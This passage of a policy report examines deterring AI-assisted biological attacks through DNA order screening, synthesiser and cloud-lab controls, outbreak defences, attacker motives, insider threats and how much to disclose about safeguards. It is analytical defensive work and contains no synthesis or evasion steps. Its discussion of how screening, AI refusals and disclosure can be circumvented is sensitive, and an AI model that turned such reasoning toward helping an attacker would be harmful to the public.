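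Standards can make screening cheaper as well as stricter. A company that screens carefully pays for staff and sometimes delivers late, while the public gets nearly all the benefit. If every competitor has the same costs, no company loses customers by screening carefully. Most of the suppliers RAND interviewed preferred mandatory rules for this reason, although some expected smaller firms to need help.

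### DNA machines, remote laboratories and controlled lists

Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the spot, so no outside supplier examines each order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes earlier American guidance recommending that manufacturers check who was buying when selling the machine, and identify dangerous sequences before the machine made them. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the 2024 framework did not bind manufacturers or customers outside federally funded research.

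The November policy is stricter for the machines it covers. They must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines but doesn't require it. IFP thinks that building controls into new machines now, while few laboratories own one, would be far easier than altering thousands later, and that seems right. Because the machines are expensive and rarely bought, careful checks on buyers also add little to the price and delay few people.

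Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and contract research companies do something similar with human staff. Both could become more important to security as automation improves, because they sell some of the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo never acquired. They are also a good place for checks, because they can see much more of a project than a DNA company filling one order, and can ask what the project is for.

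Controls on these services are at an early stage. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, announce a new Sentinel Bio programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and stocks of living pathogens. They also want to develop ways to report warning signs to the police. Someone who approaches several companies might look harmless to each of them but suspicious to an investigator who could see all the requests. That is a strong argument for sharing reports, but giving investigators such a broad view of customers' requests also raises privacy concerns.

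Government controls on the most dangerous organisms are much older. The US Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as the only overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 entries on the program's list, or about 150 including export controls. These lists give laboratories and suppliers a clear rule to follow.

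Lists used to screen DNA orders include only known threats, and CSIS warns that they will fall behind if AI becomes able to design new dangerous organisms. CSIS proposes screening sequences by their predicted function as well as by their resemblance to listed ones. For now, the gap in the lists matters more for experts and states than for most non-state actors because, by Anthropic's assessment, making a new kind of weapon still requires rare expertise.

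Equipment control lists probably deter even less. Universities, hospitals, breweries and food companies all buy ordinary laboratory equipment, so a sale is very weak evidence of a plot, as is a flagged conversation with a chatbot. Export controls on specialised equipment can still delay a state programme that needs it in quantity, but a small group would be less likely to notice the controls.

### What happened when governments controlled drug ingredients

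Nobody has measured whether screening deters biological attackers. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, so there are no known attacks to compare before and after a new rule. The illegal drug trade provides better data, because drug makers also depend on ingredients with legitimate uses and respond within weeks when they lose a supply.

*The War on Drugs* (2009), by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, examines one of the largest interventions against the supply of illegal drugs. In 1995 the American authorities shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the country's ingredients for methamphetamine. The price of the drug tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related admissions fell by half at hospitals and by 35 percent at treatment programs.

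The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. The disruption was still longer and deeper than the one of about six weeks that followed the seizure of the booter websites.

Methamphetamine makers had a strong incentive to replace lost suppliers because doing so could bring them millions of dollars in sales. Biological attackers don't form a market that suppliers can profit from, and few of them can learn from one another's experience, so a biological plot might take much longer to recover from the loss of a supplier. But halving production for a year is a much smaller success against a weapon that could start an epidemic than against a drug.

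The methamphetamine results also provide little evidence about deterrence. Production fell because makers couldn't get the ingredients, which is defence, and the recovery suggests that most of them never lost interest in making the drug. A better test would be whether the difficulty of finding ingredients put off people who had not yet started.

Controls on explosives are closer to the terrorism case but harder to study. A 2019 EU regulation controls chemicals that people can use to make bombs, through measures such as identity checks and licences. RAND uses it as a model for DNA screening because both cover goods with many honest buyers and a few dangerous ones. It draws administrative lessons about telling everyone in the supply chain what the rules are, enforcing them consistently and planning for online sales. These lessons are useful, but they don't show how many attacks the regulation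 prevented. Homemade bombings in Europe, like biological attacks, are so infrequent that a simple count before and after 2019 would prove little.

### Cost, privacy and the burden on science

Checking sequences costs a supplier very little because free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so on the cheapest of these the human check would add 20 percent to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. A supplier that checked regular customers only once would spend less.

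Estimates of the benefits of screening are large, but they depend on guesses about very rare events. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. RAND compared three approaches for the EU and estimated their average net benefits over ten years.

| Approach | Estimated net benefit per year |
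|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

RAND puts the benefit of the mandatory option at about €6 for every €1 of cost, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year, including research that scientists delay, abandon or move abroad. If the costs are right, mandatory screening would be worth having unless RAND overestimated the prevented harm by more than a factor of six. That is possible, because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack precisely. RAND also assumes that screening deters some attackers, so its figures aren't evidence that it does. A gift from Sentinel Bio helped fund the study. The British result is smaller but also supports screening.

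The ranking of the three approaches is more reliable than the amounts because it follows from the weakest-supplier problem. Voluntary guidance leaves attackers more companies to choose from. RAND also estimates that wider adoption outside Europe would raise the EU's net benefits by about half, without further European rules.

For honest researchers, the burden would mostly be delay. Some suppliers told RAND that broader rules might flag more harmless orders for diagnostic tests, and that customers with tight deadlines would go elsewhere. Others had seen no loss of business from screening. BioTech New Zealand, an industry group, asked legislators to remove the Gene Technology Bill's limits on importing and using synthetic DNA. At American universities, the new policy will fall partly on biosafety officers, and 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects their workload to grow enormously.

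Like verified access to AI models, customer checks favour people with established credentials. Reviewers consider publications and institutional affiliations, which a new company or community laboratory may not have. Suppliers can reduce this unfairness by accepting other evidence, such as a reference from a known laboratory, but each additional form of evidence is another that an impostor could forge.

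Privacy becomes a larger problem as the checks become more effective. A list of DNA orders can reveal a company's unannounced product or a scientist's unpublished idea, and under the American policy suppliers will keep these records for eight years or more. IFP describes a system that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every DNA supplier and AI company. This would save time and make suspicious patterns easier to spot, but it could create a single record of much of a scientist's work. RAND warns of a "chilling effect", based on experience with rules against money laundering, in which researchers avoid legitimate projects because they fear rejection or tracking.

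This risk would be smaller if suppliers kept the records themselves and handed them over only when an order raised a specific concern, and if police had to delete reports that came to nothing. These limits would weaken deterrence very little, because a would-be attacker worries about whether a suspicious order will be investigated and has no reason to care how long the government keeps files on everyone else.

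The benefits also depend on how long screening keeps working. Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted screening for years, accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. RAND's estimates cover ten years, and US policy calls for a review at least every four. Both periods are long given how fast AI is advancing, so NIST will probably have to update its tests much more often than the White House reviews the policy.

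## Can better outbreak defences make an attack seem pointless?

Limits on AI models and checks on DNA orders make a biological attack harder to carry out, but both may weaken as AI and biotechnology improve. Outbreak defences reduce the harm an attack does, whichever model, supplier or laboratory the attacker used, though an attempt remains possible. In the earlier formula, they lower V, the value of success, while the other measures mostly lower p, the chance of success. They can deter only people who want the harm that the defences would prevent and who expect the defences to work.

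### How defences shrink an outbreak

Cases of a contagious disease multiply, so responding early matters a great deal. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every four days, health officials who respond 20 days earlier face one thirty-second as many cases. To spot outbreaks sooner, laboratories can read the genetic sequences of germs in patients' samples or in sewage, where traces may appear before hospitals fill up.

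Masks, better ventilation and air filters can slow an airborne disease before anyone knows much about it. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and these measures prevent 60 percent of infections. Each person then infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 11 new cases instead of about 100,000. Real results would be worse, because some people won't wear masks and filters only help in buildings that already have them.

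Vaccines take longer. One COVID-19 vaccine reached clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months, compared with the usual ten years or more (Parthemore and Weber, 2021, *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*). An epidemic can still kill a great many people in 11 months, so the quicker measures have to hold it back until a vaccine arrives.

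### Denial or just damage control?

Parthemore and Weber, both former Pentagon officials, want the United States to combine these defences into an explicit strategy of deterrence by denial that would make mass-casualty biological attacks "so ineffective as to be futile". They mainly have hostile governments in mind. Between 2011 and 2015, American and South Korean forces practised responding to a North Korean biological attack, partly to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. Parthemore and Weber consider threats of nuclear retaliation riskier and probably less effective than denial, and want the United States to stop using them to deter biological attacks.

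About two weeks later Al Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force centre for deterrence studies, replied in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (2021). He argues that there are too many possible agents and too many unprotected cities for the United States to convince an adversary that any attack would fail. He regards the exercises and the vaccine programme as ways to reduce casualties and would keep punishment as the main deterrent. He notes that academics see more promise in denying terrorists weapons material, money and state sponsors.

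Mauroni is right that no country could make every attack fail, but a measure that reduces casualties can still deter if someone gives up on an attack because of it. Parthemore and Weber don't show that anyone has given up for this reason, which weakens their case. North Korea did not attack in those years, but it might not have attacked even without the defences.

*Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, makes the stronger objection that a response after the attack does not set the attacker back enough to deter by itself. Security and national stability may suffer while the country is still responding. This is a serious problem if the attacker wants disruption, because some disruption happens before even a fast recovery. It matters less if the attacker wants millions of deaths and the response prevents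 most of them.

### Is resilience something new?

In August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a much larger plan, *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was the White House homeland security adviser until 2025. *Deterrence by Resilience* argues that denial and punishment are not enough against biological threats, because investigators may struggle to identify an attacker and some attackers are terrorists or governments that tolerate a lot of risk. It presents deterrence by resilience as a new model, in which a country would limit the effects of an attack and recover quickly, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits".

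Resilience is mostly denial by the Belfer plan's own definitions. The plan defines deterrence by denial as keeping an adversary from obtaining capabilities or from achieving its objectives in using them. Resilience fits the second part, because an attacker whose epidemic fizzles out has not achieved the objective. Parthemore and Weber proposed much the same thing five years earlier and called it denial.

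The wider plan also contains the older forms of deterrence. Its prevention measures include rules for AI models and mandatory DNA screening, which keep attackers from getting the means to attack. It would also improve attribution, which is finding out who was behind an attack. In Goldsmith's *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall explains that attribution makes it possible to threaten retaliation, which is deterrence by punishment.

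Treating resilience separately from denial has some precedent. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, describes a US defence strategy that would deter through denial, resilience and "cost imposition", which means making an attacker suffer consequences. The Department of Defense's *NDS Fact Sheet* on its 2022 strategy defines resilience as the ability to "withstand, fight through, and recover quickly from disruption". The distinction helps planners, because protecting a target and restoring services afterwards are different jobs. But both deter in the same way, by convincing the attacker that there is too little to gain.

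A new name can make old problems easy to overlook. Whether resilience deters attackers still depends on what they know, believe and want. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that better cyber defence and resilience remain essential but create less deterrence by denial than officials often assume.

### What the attacker wants

Outbreak defences could have their largest effect on the people whom barriers deter least. In the earlier example, a person who values success at 1,000 will try if their chance is above 2 percent, so deterring them takes eleven barriers, each of which they have a 70 percent chance of passing. If this person wants mass death, considers a contained outbreak worthless, and expects the authorities to contain nine outbreaks in ten, success is worth only 100 to them on average, and their threshold rises to 20 percent. Five barriers would then be enough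 to deter them, because their chance of passing all five is about 17 percent.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the defences seem. If the same person expects the authorities to contain only half of all outbreaks, success is worth 500 and the threshold is 4 percent, so they try.

The deterrent effect of better defences also depends on the attacker's motive. Suppose another attacker values success at 1,000 but wants publicity, and would get 90 percent of that value from a contained outbreak. Even if they expect the authorities to contain nine outbreaks in ten, their threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2 percent.

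| What the attacker wants | What a contained outbreak still gives them | Prospects for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Little | Good, if they believe the defences work |
| Concessions from a government | Some, if the public panics | Uncertain |
| Fear or publicity | Most of it | Poor |
| Harm to a particular person | All of it | Very poor |

Even a small attack can have very large effects, as the anthrax letters did. Faster vaccines would not have reduced those effects much. Calm and accurate public information might reduce fear, but news organisations would still cover even a failed biological attack heavily.

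Grudges, delusions and other idiosyncratic motives also drove about 17 percent of the biological incidents in START's POICN database, according to *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022). These perpetrators are most likely to attack individuals, and a national system for containing epidemics has almost no bearing on such attacks.

Some groups do want to kill on a vast scale. RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago, sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity so that enlightened environmentalists could repopulate the Earth. In principle, outbreak defences frustrate this aim. But Aum Shinrikyo persisted despite repeated failure, and a group that thinks prophecy favours it may doubt that the defences would stop it.

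Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane are more pessimistic in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection. They would influence governments by changing what they stand to gain or lose from biological weapons. Against non-state actors, they think it works better to keep materials, equipment and expertise out of reach, because such groups have fewer resources and often don't share the rational goals of states. Even Sherwood-Randall, the leading advocate of deterrence by resilience, told Goldsmith that lone attackers are harder to deter and that "we may not be able to deter those kinds of actors", which is one reason she wants the country ready to respond.

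### What COVID-19 taught attackers

Would-be attackers learn about outbreak defences mostly by watching outbreaks. COVID-19 was the largest test of those defences in a century, and many of the results were discouraging for defenders. Parthemore and Weber warned in 2021, when more than 650,000 Americans had died of it, that adversaries would keep thinking about how to exploit such failures. Yassif and colleagues also think the pandemic may have made biological weapons more attractive.

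Ackerman and colleagues expected the effect to vary by type of group. They thought the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists, some far-right extremists who want society to collapse, and some Islamist extremists. It would probably discourage most other terrorists from using contagious diseases, because COVID-19 spread almost everywhere and a group that released something similar could kill its own supporters. They concluded the pandemic had changed the overall threat very little. Their reasoning is convincing, though it was expert judgment based on past cases and did not measure what terrorists thought.

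The pandemic had discouraged most groups because it spread uncontrollably, not because the response was strong. Better defences could therefore weaken one restraint, since a group that expected the authorities to contain an outbreak might worry less about harming its own supporters. This effect is probably small, because a group that wants limited damage has easier ways to cause it, and many groups' supporters live in countries with weak health systems, where an outbreak would be hardest to contain.

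The few groups that welcome uncontrolled spread could find both discouragement and encouragement in the pandemic. Scientists produced vaccines with unprecedented speed, yet more than a million Americans died. In a March 2022 poll that Ackerman and colleagues cite, more than 20 percent of Americans were still unwilling to be vaccinated. An attacker could reasonably conclude that new vaccines would work but many people would refuse them.

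START's list, which runs to 2024, shows no attack with a contagious agent since the pandemic began, which is mildly reassuring. But Ackerman and colleagues point out that COVID-19 might still encourage an attack decades from now, if a future apocalyptic group sees it as proof of what a disease can do.

A country can change this lesson by handling the next outbreak well. Natural outbreaks test health systems regularly and in public, while a bridge's defences against attack may never be tested. Rapid containment would give potential attackers better evidence of strong defences than any official statement. Another badly handled outbreak would suggest weak defences, as would a failed response to an actual attack. Richard Danzig and his colleagues, quoted by Ackerman and his co-authors, warned that a failed response to an attack would encourage further attacks.

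Official statements can play a part in deterrence. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for biological defence policy, presented a plan to tell adversaries explicitly that the United States can deny them the benefits of a biological attack (Tune, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, 2026). The plan would deliver new detection tools and medicines first to American forces in the Indo-Pacific. That may impress a foreign army, but a terrorist who plans to attack a city will care much more about how well its hospitals and health department work.

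### When defence looks like offence

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose research on tacit knowledge helps explain why weapons programmes fail, opposes using biodefence for deterrence by denial. In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, she says a credible defence would need rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, drug companies that can adapt quickly, good coordination between levels of government, and public cooperation. COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked these. She argues that claiming to be ready when defences are weak could invite states and terrorists to develop biological weapons.

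The list shows how much harder this is than protecting a bridge. A government can post guards without asking the public, but it can't contain an epidemic unless millions of people cooperate. Her warning about false claims is also sound, but it is an argument against exaggerating the defences, and it gets weaker as they improve.

Her other objection is that biodefence can look like preparation for a biological attack. The same laboratories, skills and pathogens can serve both purposes, and governments have often misjudged one another. The United States started its own biological weapons programme during the Second World War partly because it feared a German one, although Hitler had banned such weapons. In 2003 it invaded Iraq partly over mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist. Russia has falsely claimed for years that American-funded laboratories in former Soviet countries are a cover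 for weapons work. A large Pentagon programme, especially one with laboratories abroad, would give Russia more material for such claims.

This problem mainly concerns states, but it could also increase the danger from non-state actors. If suspicion led another government to start a weapons programme, more people would learn skills they could later misuse. A larger biodefence programme also gives more insiders access to dangerous material, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case had.

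Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's remedy is to improve detection and response as part of ordinary public health, under a civilian agency such as the Department of Health and Human Services. Civilian programmes already get most of the money. Mauroni put American public health spending on infectious diseases at about $20 billion a year in 2021, compared with about $2 billion for the Pentagon's biodefence work. Some defences, such as air filters in schools and stocks of masks, also raise little suspicion whoever runs them, because they are useless as weapons. Secret laboratory research on dangerous pathogens is bound to worry other countries.

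She would discourage attackers by publicising how hard biological weapons are to make, a policy she calls dissuasion. In this report's terms, that is still deterrence by denial, because it works by making people expect to fail. It costs far less than rebuilding a health system. But the message has to stay true, and AI models have already begun to give better laboratory advice than they did when she wrote. Outbreak defences would still reduce the harm if attacks became easier to carry out.

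### Slow to build and easy to cut

Outbreak defences take years to build. A US Army strategy from September 2026 aims to have soldiers ready to fight through biological attacks by 2035, as Tucker reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026). Much of the Belfer plan, including a national early-warning system and a public-private research institute, needs new laws. Goldsmith doubted that Congress would act without strong presidential leadership, which he did not expect from the current administration. Sherwood-Randall agreed that the country had not yet seen such leadership.

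She also told him that the plan needs all its parts to have the strategic effect she wants. That standard is too strict, because a partial improvement could discourage some attackers and would limit the damage done by the rest. Each part is worth having even while Congress argues about the others.

The strongest reason to build these defences is that they would reduce the harm from natural pandemics. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output worldwide through 2024. If, as a rough guess, a natural pandemic this costly comes once in 50 years and better defences would cut the losses by a tenth, they would save about $28 billion a year on average, as well as saving lives, even if they deterred no one. Ackerman and colleagues recommend preparing for disease in general because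 the response to a deliberate epidemic would be much the same as the response to a natural one.

Parthemore and Weber still see advantages in talking about deterrence, which they think would give scattered programmes a common purpose and help commanders explain to soldiers why vaccination matters. It might also protect budgets, because politicians tend to lose interest in public health between outbreaks. But a security purpose does not guarantee funding. In April 2021 the Biden White House told the Pentagon to prioritise working with other countries to reduce biological threats, yet the department's first budget under Biden cut its main programme for that work by nearly 45 percent.

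## Where does the logic of deterrence break down?

Denial discourages some people and fails completely with others, so defenders need to know whom they face. In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026), Steph Guerra and colleagues match defences to different kinds of attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that they concentrated on preventing a release rather than coping with one, and considered only attacks at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19. By reported deaths, that would be at least 70 million people. No non-state actor has come anywhere near that, so RAND's profiles of attackers must rest partly on judgement.

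RAND describes six actor profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources up to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. It sets out nine measures against them in four classes, which Axios summarises as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. The recommendations include protecting biological datasets and design tools, some of which anyone can now download. RAND also counts preparedness for outbreaks as a form of deterrence.

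AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could also pool their warning signs. Suppose each of three organisations sees a sign that also applies to 1 in 100 of its harmless customers. Any one sign would flag far too many people to investigate. If the three signs were unrelated, only 1 in a million harmless customers would show all of them. Real signs are related, because an honest virologist asks AI about viruses and also orders viral DNA, but pooling should still narrow the search considerably.

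RAND's central finding is a trade-off between how easily attackers can be disrupted and how easily they can be deterred. Ideologically driven groups, for example, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are the reverse. A state has its own laboratories and scientists, so a refused order barely slows it, but it also has a territory and a government to lose. Much of the difference in how easily the two are deterred probably comes from the threat of punishment, so the finding doesn't show that denial works better on states.

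The trade-off is less reassuring because some attackers are both well funded and hard to discourage. ScholarPeer classes well-funded groups with states as attackers that governments mostly can't block. Aum Shinrikyo had a fortune and kept trying despite years of failure, and AI could give the next such group some of the skill that Aum lacked.

Several of the nine measures would weaken if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Until then, governments will depend on defences that can fail to deter in predictable ways.

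### Attackers who would accept almost any odds

Someone who wants success badly enough will try at very low odds. In the earlier worked example, making success ten times as valuable cut the threshold for trying from 20 percent to 2 percent, and an apocalyptic believer may value success far more than ten times as much. A person who already means to die and wants to take others with them poses much the same problem, because they lose very little if they fail.

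Such people seem to be rare, even among terrorists. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* lists publicity, legitimacy, intimidation, recruitment and polarisation as the goals of terrorist organisations, most of which require living supporters. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, adds that biological weapons inspire disgust and can rebound on their users, which deters rational actors. A group that wants recruits can use a bomb with much less risk of turning its own side against it.

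Fanatics also have to choose between methods. Suppose the person with the 2 percent threshold has another plan worth 30 to them on average, instead of the 5 in the original example. Their threshold for a biological attack rises to 4.5 percent. If each barrier lets 70 percent of attempts through, nine barriers would deter them instead of eleven, but nine is still a lot. The argument fits small groups better than rich ones such as Aum, which could afford to pursue chemical and biological weapons at the same time.

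Deterrence also changes the mix of people still considering an attack. If 5 of 100 such people are fanatics, and a new safeguard deters 60 of the others, the share of fanatics rises from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. Police who see fewer plots after a safeguard is introduced should expect the remaining ones to be more serious on average. The safeguard can still stop fanatics, because a refused DNA order obstructs them as much as anyone else.

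### Defences that attackers have never heard of

A strict defence deters very few people if hardly anyone knows about it. If one in five would-be attackers has heard of DNA screening, and half of those give up as a result, screening deters one in ten. Making screening so strict that everyone who knew about it gave up would raise that to one in five, while making sure every would-be attacker knew about the existing screening would raise it to one in two. Nobody knows the real figures, but awareness could easily matter more than strictness.

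Guerra (2026) makes a similar point about outbreaks in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), writing that deterrence by denial "only works if these response capabilities are publicly demonstrated". Her example is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which had just funded fast vaccine development against an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

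Funding a vaccine is a weak demonstration, though. An attacker would be more impressed by an outbreak ending quickly, but such outbreaks get little news coverage, while COVID-19 filled the news for years. Would-be attackers therefore probably have a much clearer picture of failed responses than of successful ones, even if successes are more common.

More publicity is an obvious answer, but talking about biological weapons can draw attention to them, as al-Zawahiri's letter illustrates. Companies can avoid most of this risk by putting the message where only people who are already interested will see it. A DNA supplier can state on its order page that it checks customers and reports suspicious orders, and an AI company can show a similar notice when its filter blocks a request.

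Notices on order pages would probably have a modest effect, judging by the mixed results of police adverts aimed at people who searched for booters. But they have an advantage over search adverts, because the reader is about to give the company a name and address.

### What should defenders reveal?

Describing a defence in detail makes it more convincing but also helps attackers prepare for it. Suppose a company uses one of two checks, chosen at random. An attacker who has prepared for the right check passes 90 percent of the time, and one who has prepared for the wrong check passes 10 percent of the time. If the company announces which check it is using, the attacker can expect a 90 percent chance of passing. If it says only that it uses one of the two, the attacker can expect a 50 percent chance, so the vaguer announcement deters more people.

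Making the chance of success uncertain deters much less than making it look lower. A person who thinks their chance could be anything from 10 to 40 percent, with no idea which figure is likelier, expects 25 percent on average. If they need at least a 20 percent chance to go ahead, they will try, unless they particularly dislike uncertainty. An announcement has to lower their estimate to deter them, and a company's boast about its own safeguards may not do that.

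Arrests and convictions are more persuasive because they prove that somebody is checking. News reports of convictions usually contain little detail about the method, although more can come out at trial. Regulators can also let independent testers see everything and then publish only whether a company passed.

Failures are harder to handle. Publishing a weakness immediately may encourage an attacker who had assumed the defence was sound, but if researchers keep quiet, the company may never fix it. The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the company first, allow time for repairs and then publish. This should work here for anything a company can update.

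Deterrence by denial doesn't work for open-weight models, because developers can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting therefore never makes it safe for researchers to describe a weakness in such a model in detail.

The largest AI companies can't maintain complete secrecy either. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks, and the EU's AI Act has its own transparency rules (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The public needs these disclosures because a company could otherwise hide a weak safeguard by calling it confidential.

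Honest disclosure tends to emphasise weaknesses. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. A company can therefore prove that a safeguard failed, but not that it will always hold. Someone looking for encouragement to misuse a model will find it in the published failures. Companies could balance this by also reporting what happened to people who misused their models, for example how many accounts they banned and how many cases they passed to the police.

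On the whole, defenders should publicise that a check exists and what happens to people it catches, and reveal how it works only to independent testers. This makes it harder for outside researchers to judge the defences for themselves, but giving every attacker the same information would be worse.

### When AI makes a bad plan look good

An unskilled person may be unable to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. A chatbot can make this worse, because its wrong advice is as fluent as its good advice. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's team thinks AI might lower motivational barriers to biological weapons as well as technical and operational ones. Someone who would once have given up on a textbook may now feel that they have expert help.

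For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, and came away thinking that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not change this soon as much as people expect. Beginners lack the experience behind that opinion, so they may be more impressed by AI.

False confidence could add as much risk as real skill. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 1 percent. It would rise to about 2 percent if AI doubled each person's chance of success, or if AI added no skill but persuaded ten more equally capable people to try. The newcomers would probably be less capable than the people already trying, and more likely to make mistakes that the police notice, so the increase from false confidence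 would be smaller.

A developer can't easily correct this confidence. If a model explains why a plan would fail, it also shows the user what to fix. If it refuses, the user keeps the mistaken belief, and may even take the refusal as a sign that they were getting close. The safest refusal is probably one that doesn't comment on the plan. Developers and governments can still say publicly that attempts usually fail, which is true and doesn't help anyone carry one out.

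AI may also keep people going after a failure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a CNAS warning that AI could speed up non-state actors' work by helping them troubleshoot failed experiments. Even when its suggestions are poor, AI can always offer another, so a person who would otherwise have given up may try again. However, participants in the Active Site trial lost some faith in AI as they used it.

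Some of the confidence may be justified. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND's 2024 planning trial found no significant benefit, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes the contrast to different methods and measures of success.

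Whether the attacker's confidence is justified hardly matters for deterrence, but it matters a great deal for defence. An attempt based on false confidence will probably fail even without new barriers, but if the confidence is justified, the barriers have to stop the attempt.

### People who already have access

Most barriers are meant to exclude outsiders, and a working scientist can pass many of them without deceiving anyone. Guerra concedes that people with enough skill can sidestep the controls on both materials and AI.

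In the worked example, four barriers that each let 70 percent of attempts through leave an outsider with a 24 percent chance of success. An insider for whom three of the four are open has a 70 percent chance. The remaining barrier would have to stop more than 80 percent of attempts to bring that below the 20 percent threshold.

That barrier is usually the laboratory's own security. Managers can require two people to be present for the most dangerous work, keep exact records of stocks, and act when staff worry about a colleague. These rules inconvenience honest scientists, who make up nearly everyone affected, so they suit a small number of high-risk laboratories better than biology as a whole.

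Punishment is more promising against insiders, who tend to have careers, families and reputations to lose. Suppose an insider would lose 200 if caught, instead of the 50 in the original example, and thinks the police have an even chance of finding out. Their threshold becomes (5 + 10 + 100) / 100, or 115 percent, so the threat of punishment would deter them even if they were certain of success, which no barrier could do.

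Deterring attackers with the threat of being caught depends on investigators being able to trace an attack. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says most experts expect attackers to use biological agents covertly, which makes detection and attribution central. It adds that AI can help with both. Guerra thinks the prospect of investigators tracing an engineered outbreak to its source would itself discourage attackers.

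In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the political scientist Yelena Biberman argues that engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they could take countless forms, might go unnoticed and might be impossible to attribute. She is writing mainly about conflict between states, in which the suspects are whole governments and a false accusation could start a war.

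An insider is easier to find, because investigators can start with the few laboratories that hold the material and the people who work there. Even so, the FBI took almost seven years to prepare charges over the anthrax letters. That history might not do much to deter an insider who knows it. Better forensic science would help, but so would ordinary police work and colleagues who speak up early.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* that the response to AI's biological abilities has so far focused on the wrong threat actors and invested too little in defensive technology. A policy designed only around novices would miss insiders.

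### When one success is too many

Deterring most attackers is good enough for car theft but not for pandemics. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises a 2025 RAND report, warns that a single pathogen that slips through could cause a global catastrophe. RAND's team concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders' one clear advantage is better access to tools and knowledge, partly because attackers have to work in secret, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

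Zhang repeats a common version of this argument about computer security, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must guard against everything. Within a single plot, however, the plotters have to get every step right, and the defender needs to interrupt only one. Which of these matters more depends on the number of plots. If five plots each have a 1 in 100 chance of success, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With 500 such plots, at least one success is almost certain. Even partial deterrence is therefore valuable, because it helps keep the number of plots small.

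Deterrence by denial can't reduce the risk enough on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 in 100 each year without any defences, and a government wants to reduce it to 1 in 10,000. A government relying on deterrence alone would have to deter 99 in every 100 attackers, which no programme against terrorism or crime has come close to doing. But if deterrence dissuades half of attackers, barriers stop nine in ten of the rest, and a fast response contains four in five of the outbreaks that follow, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

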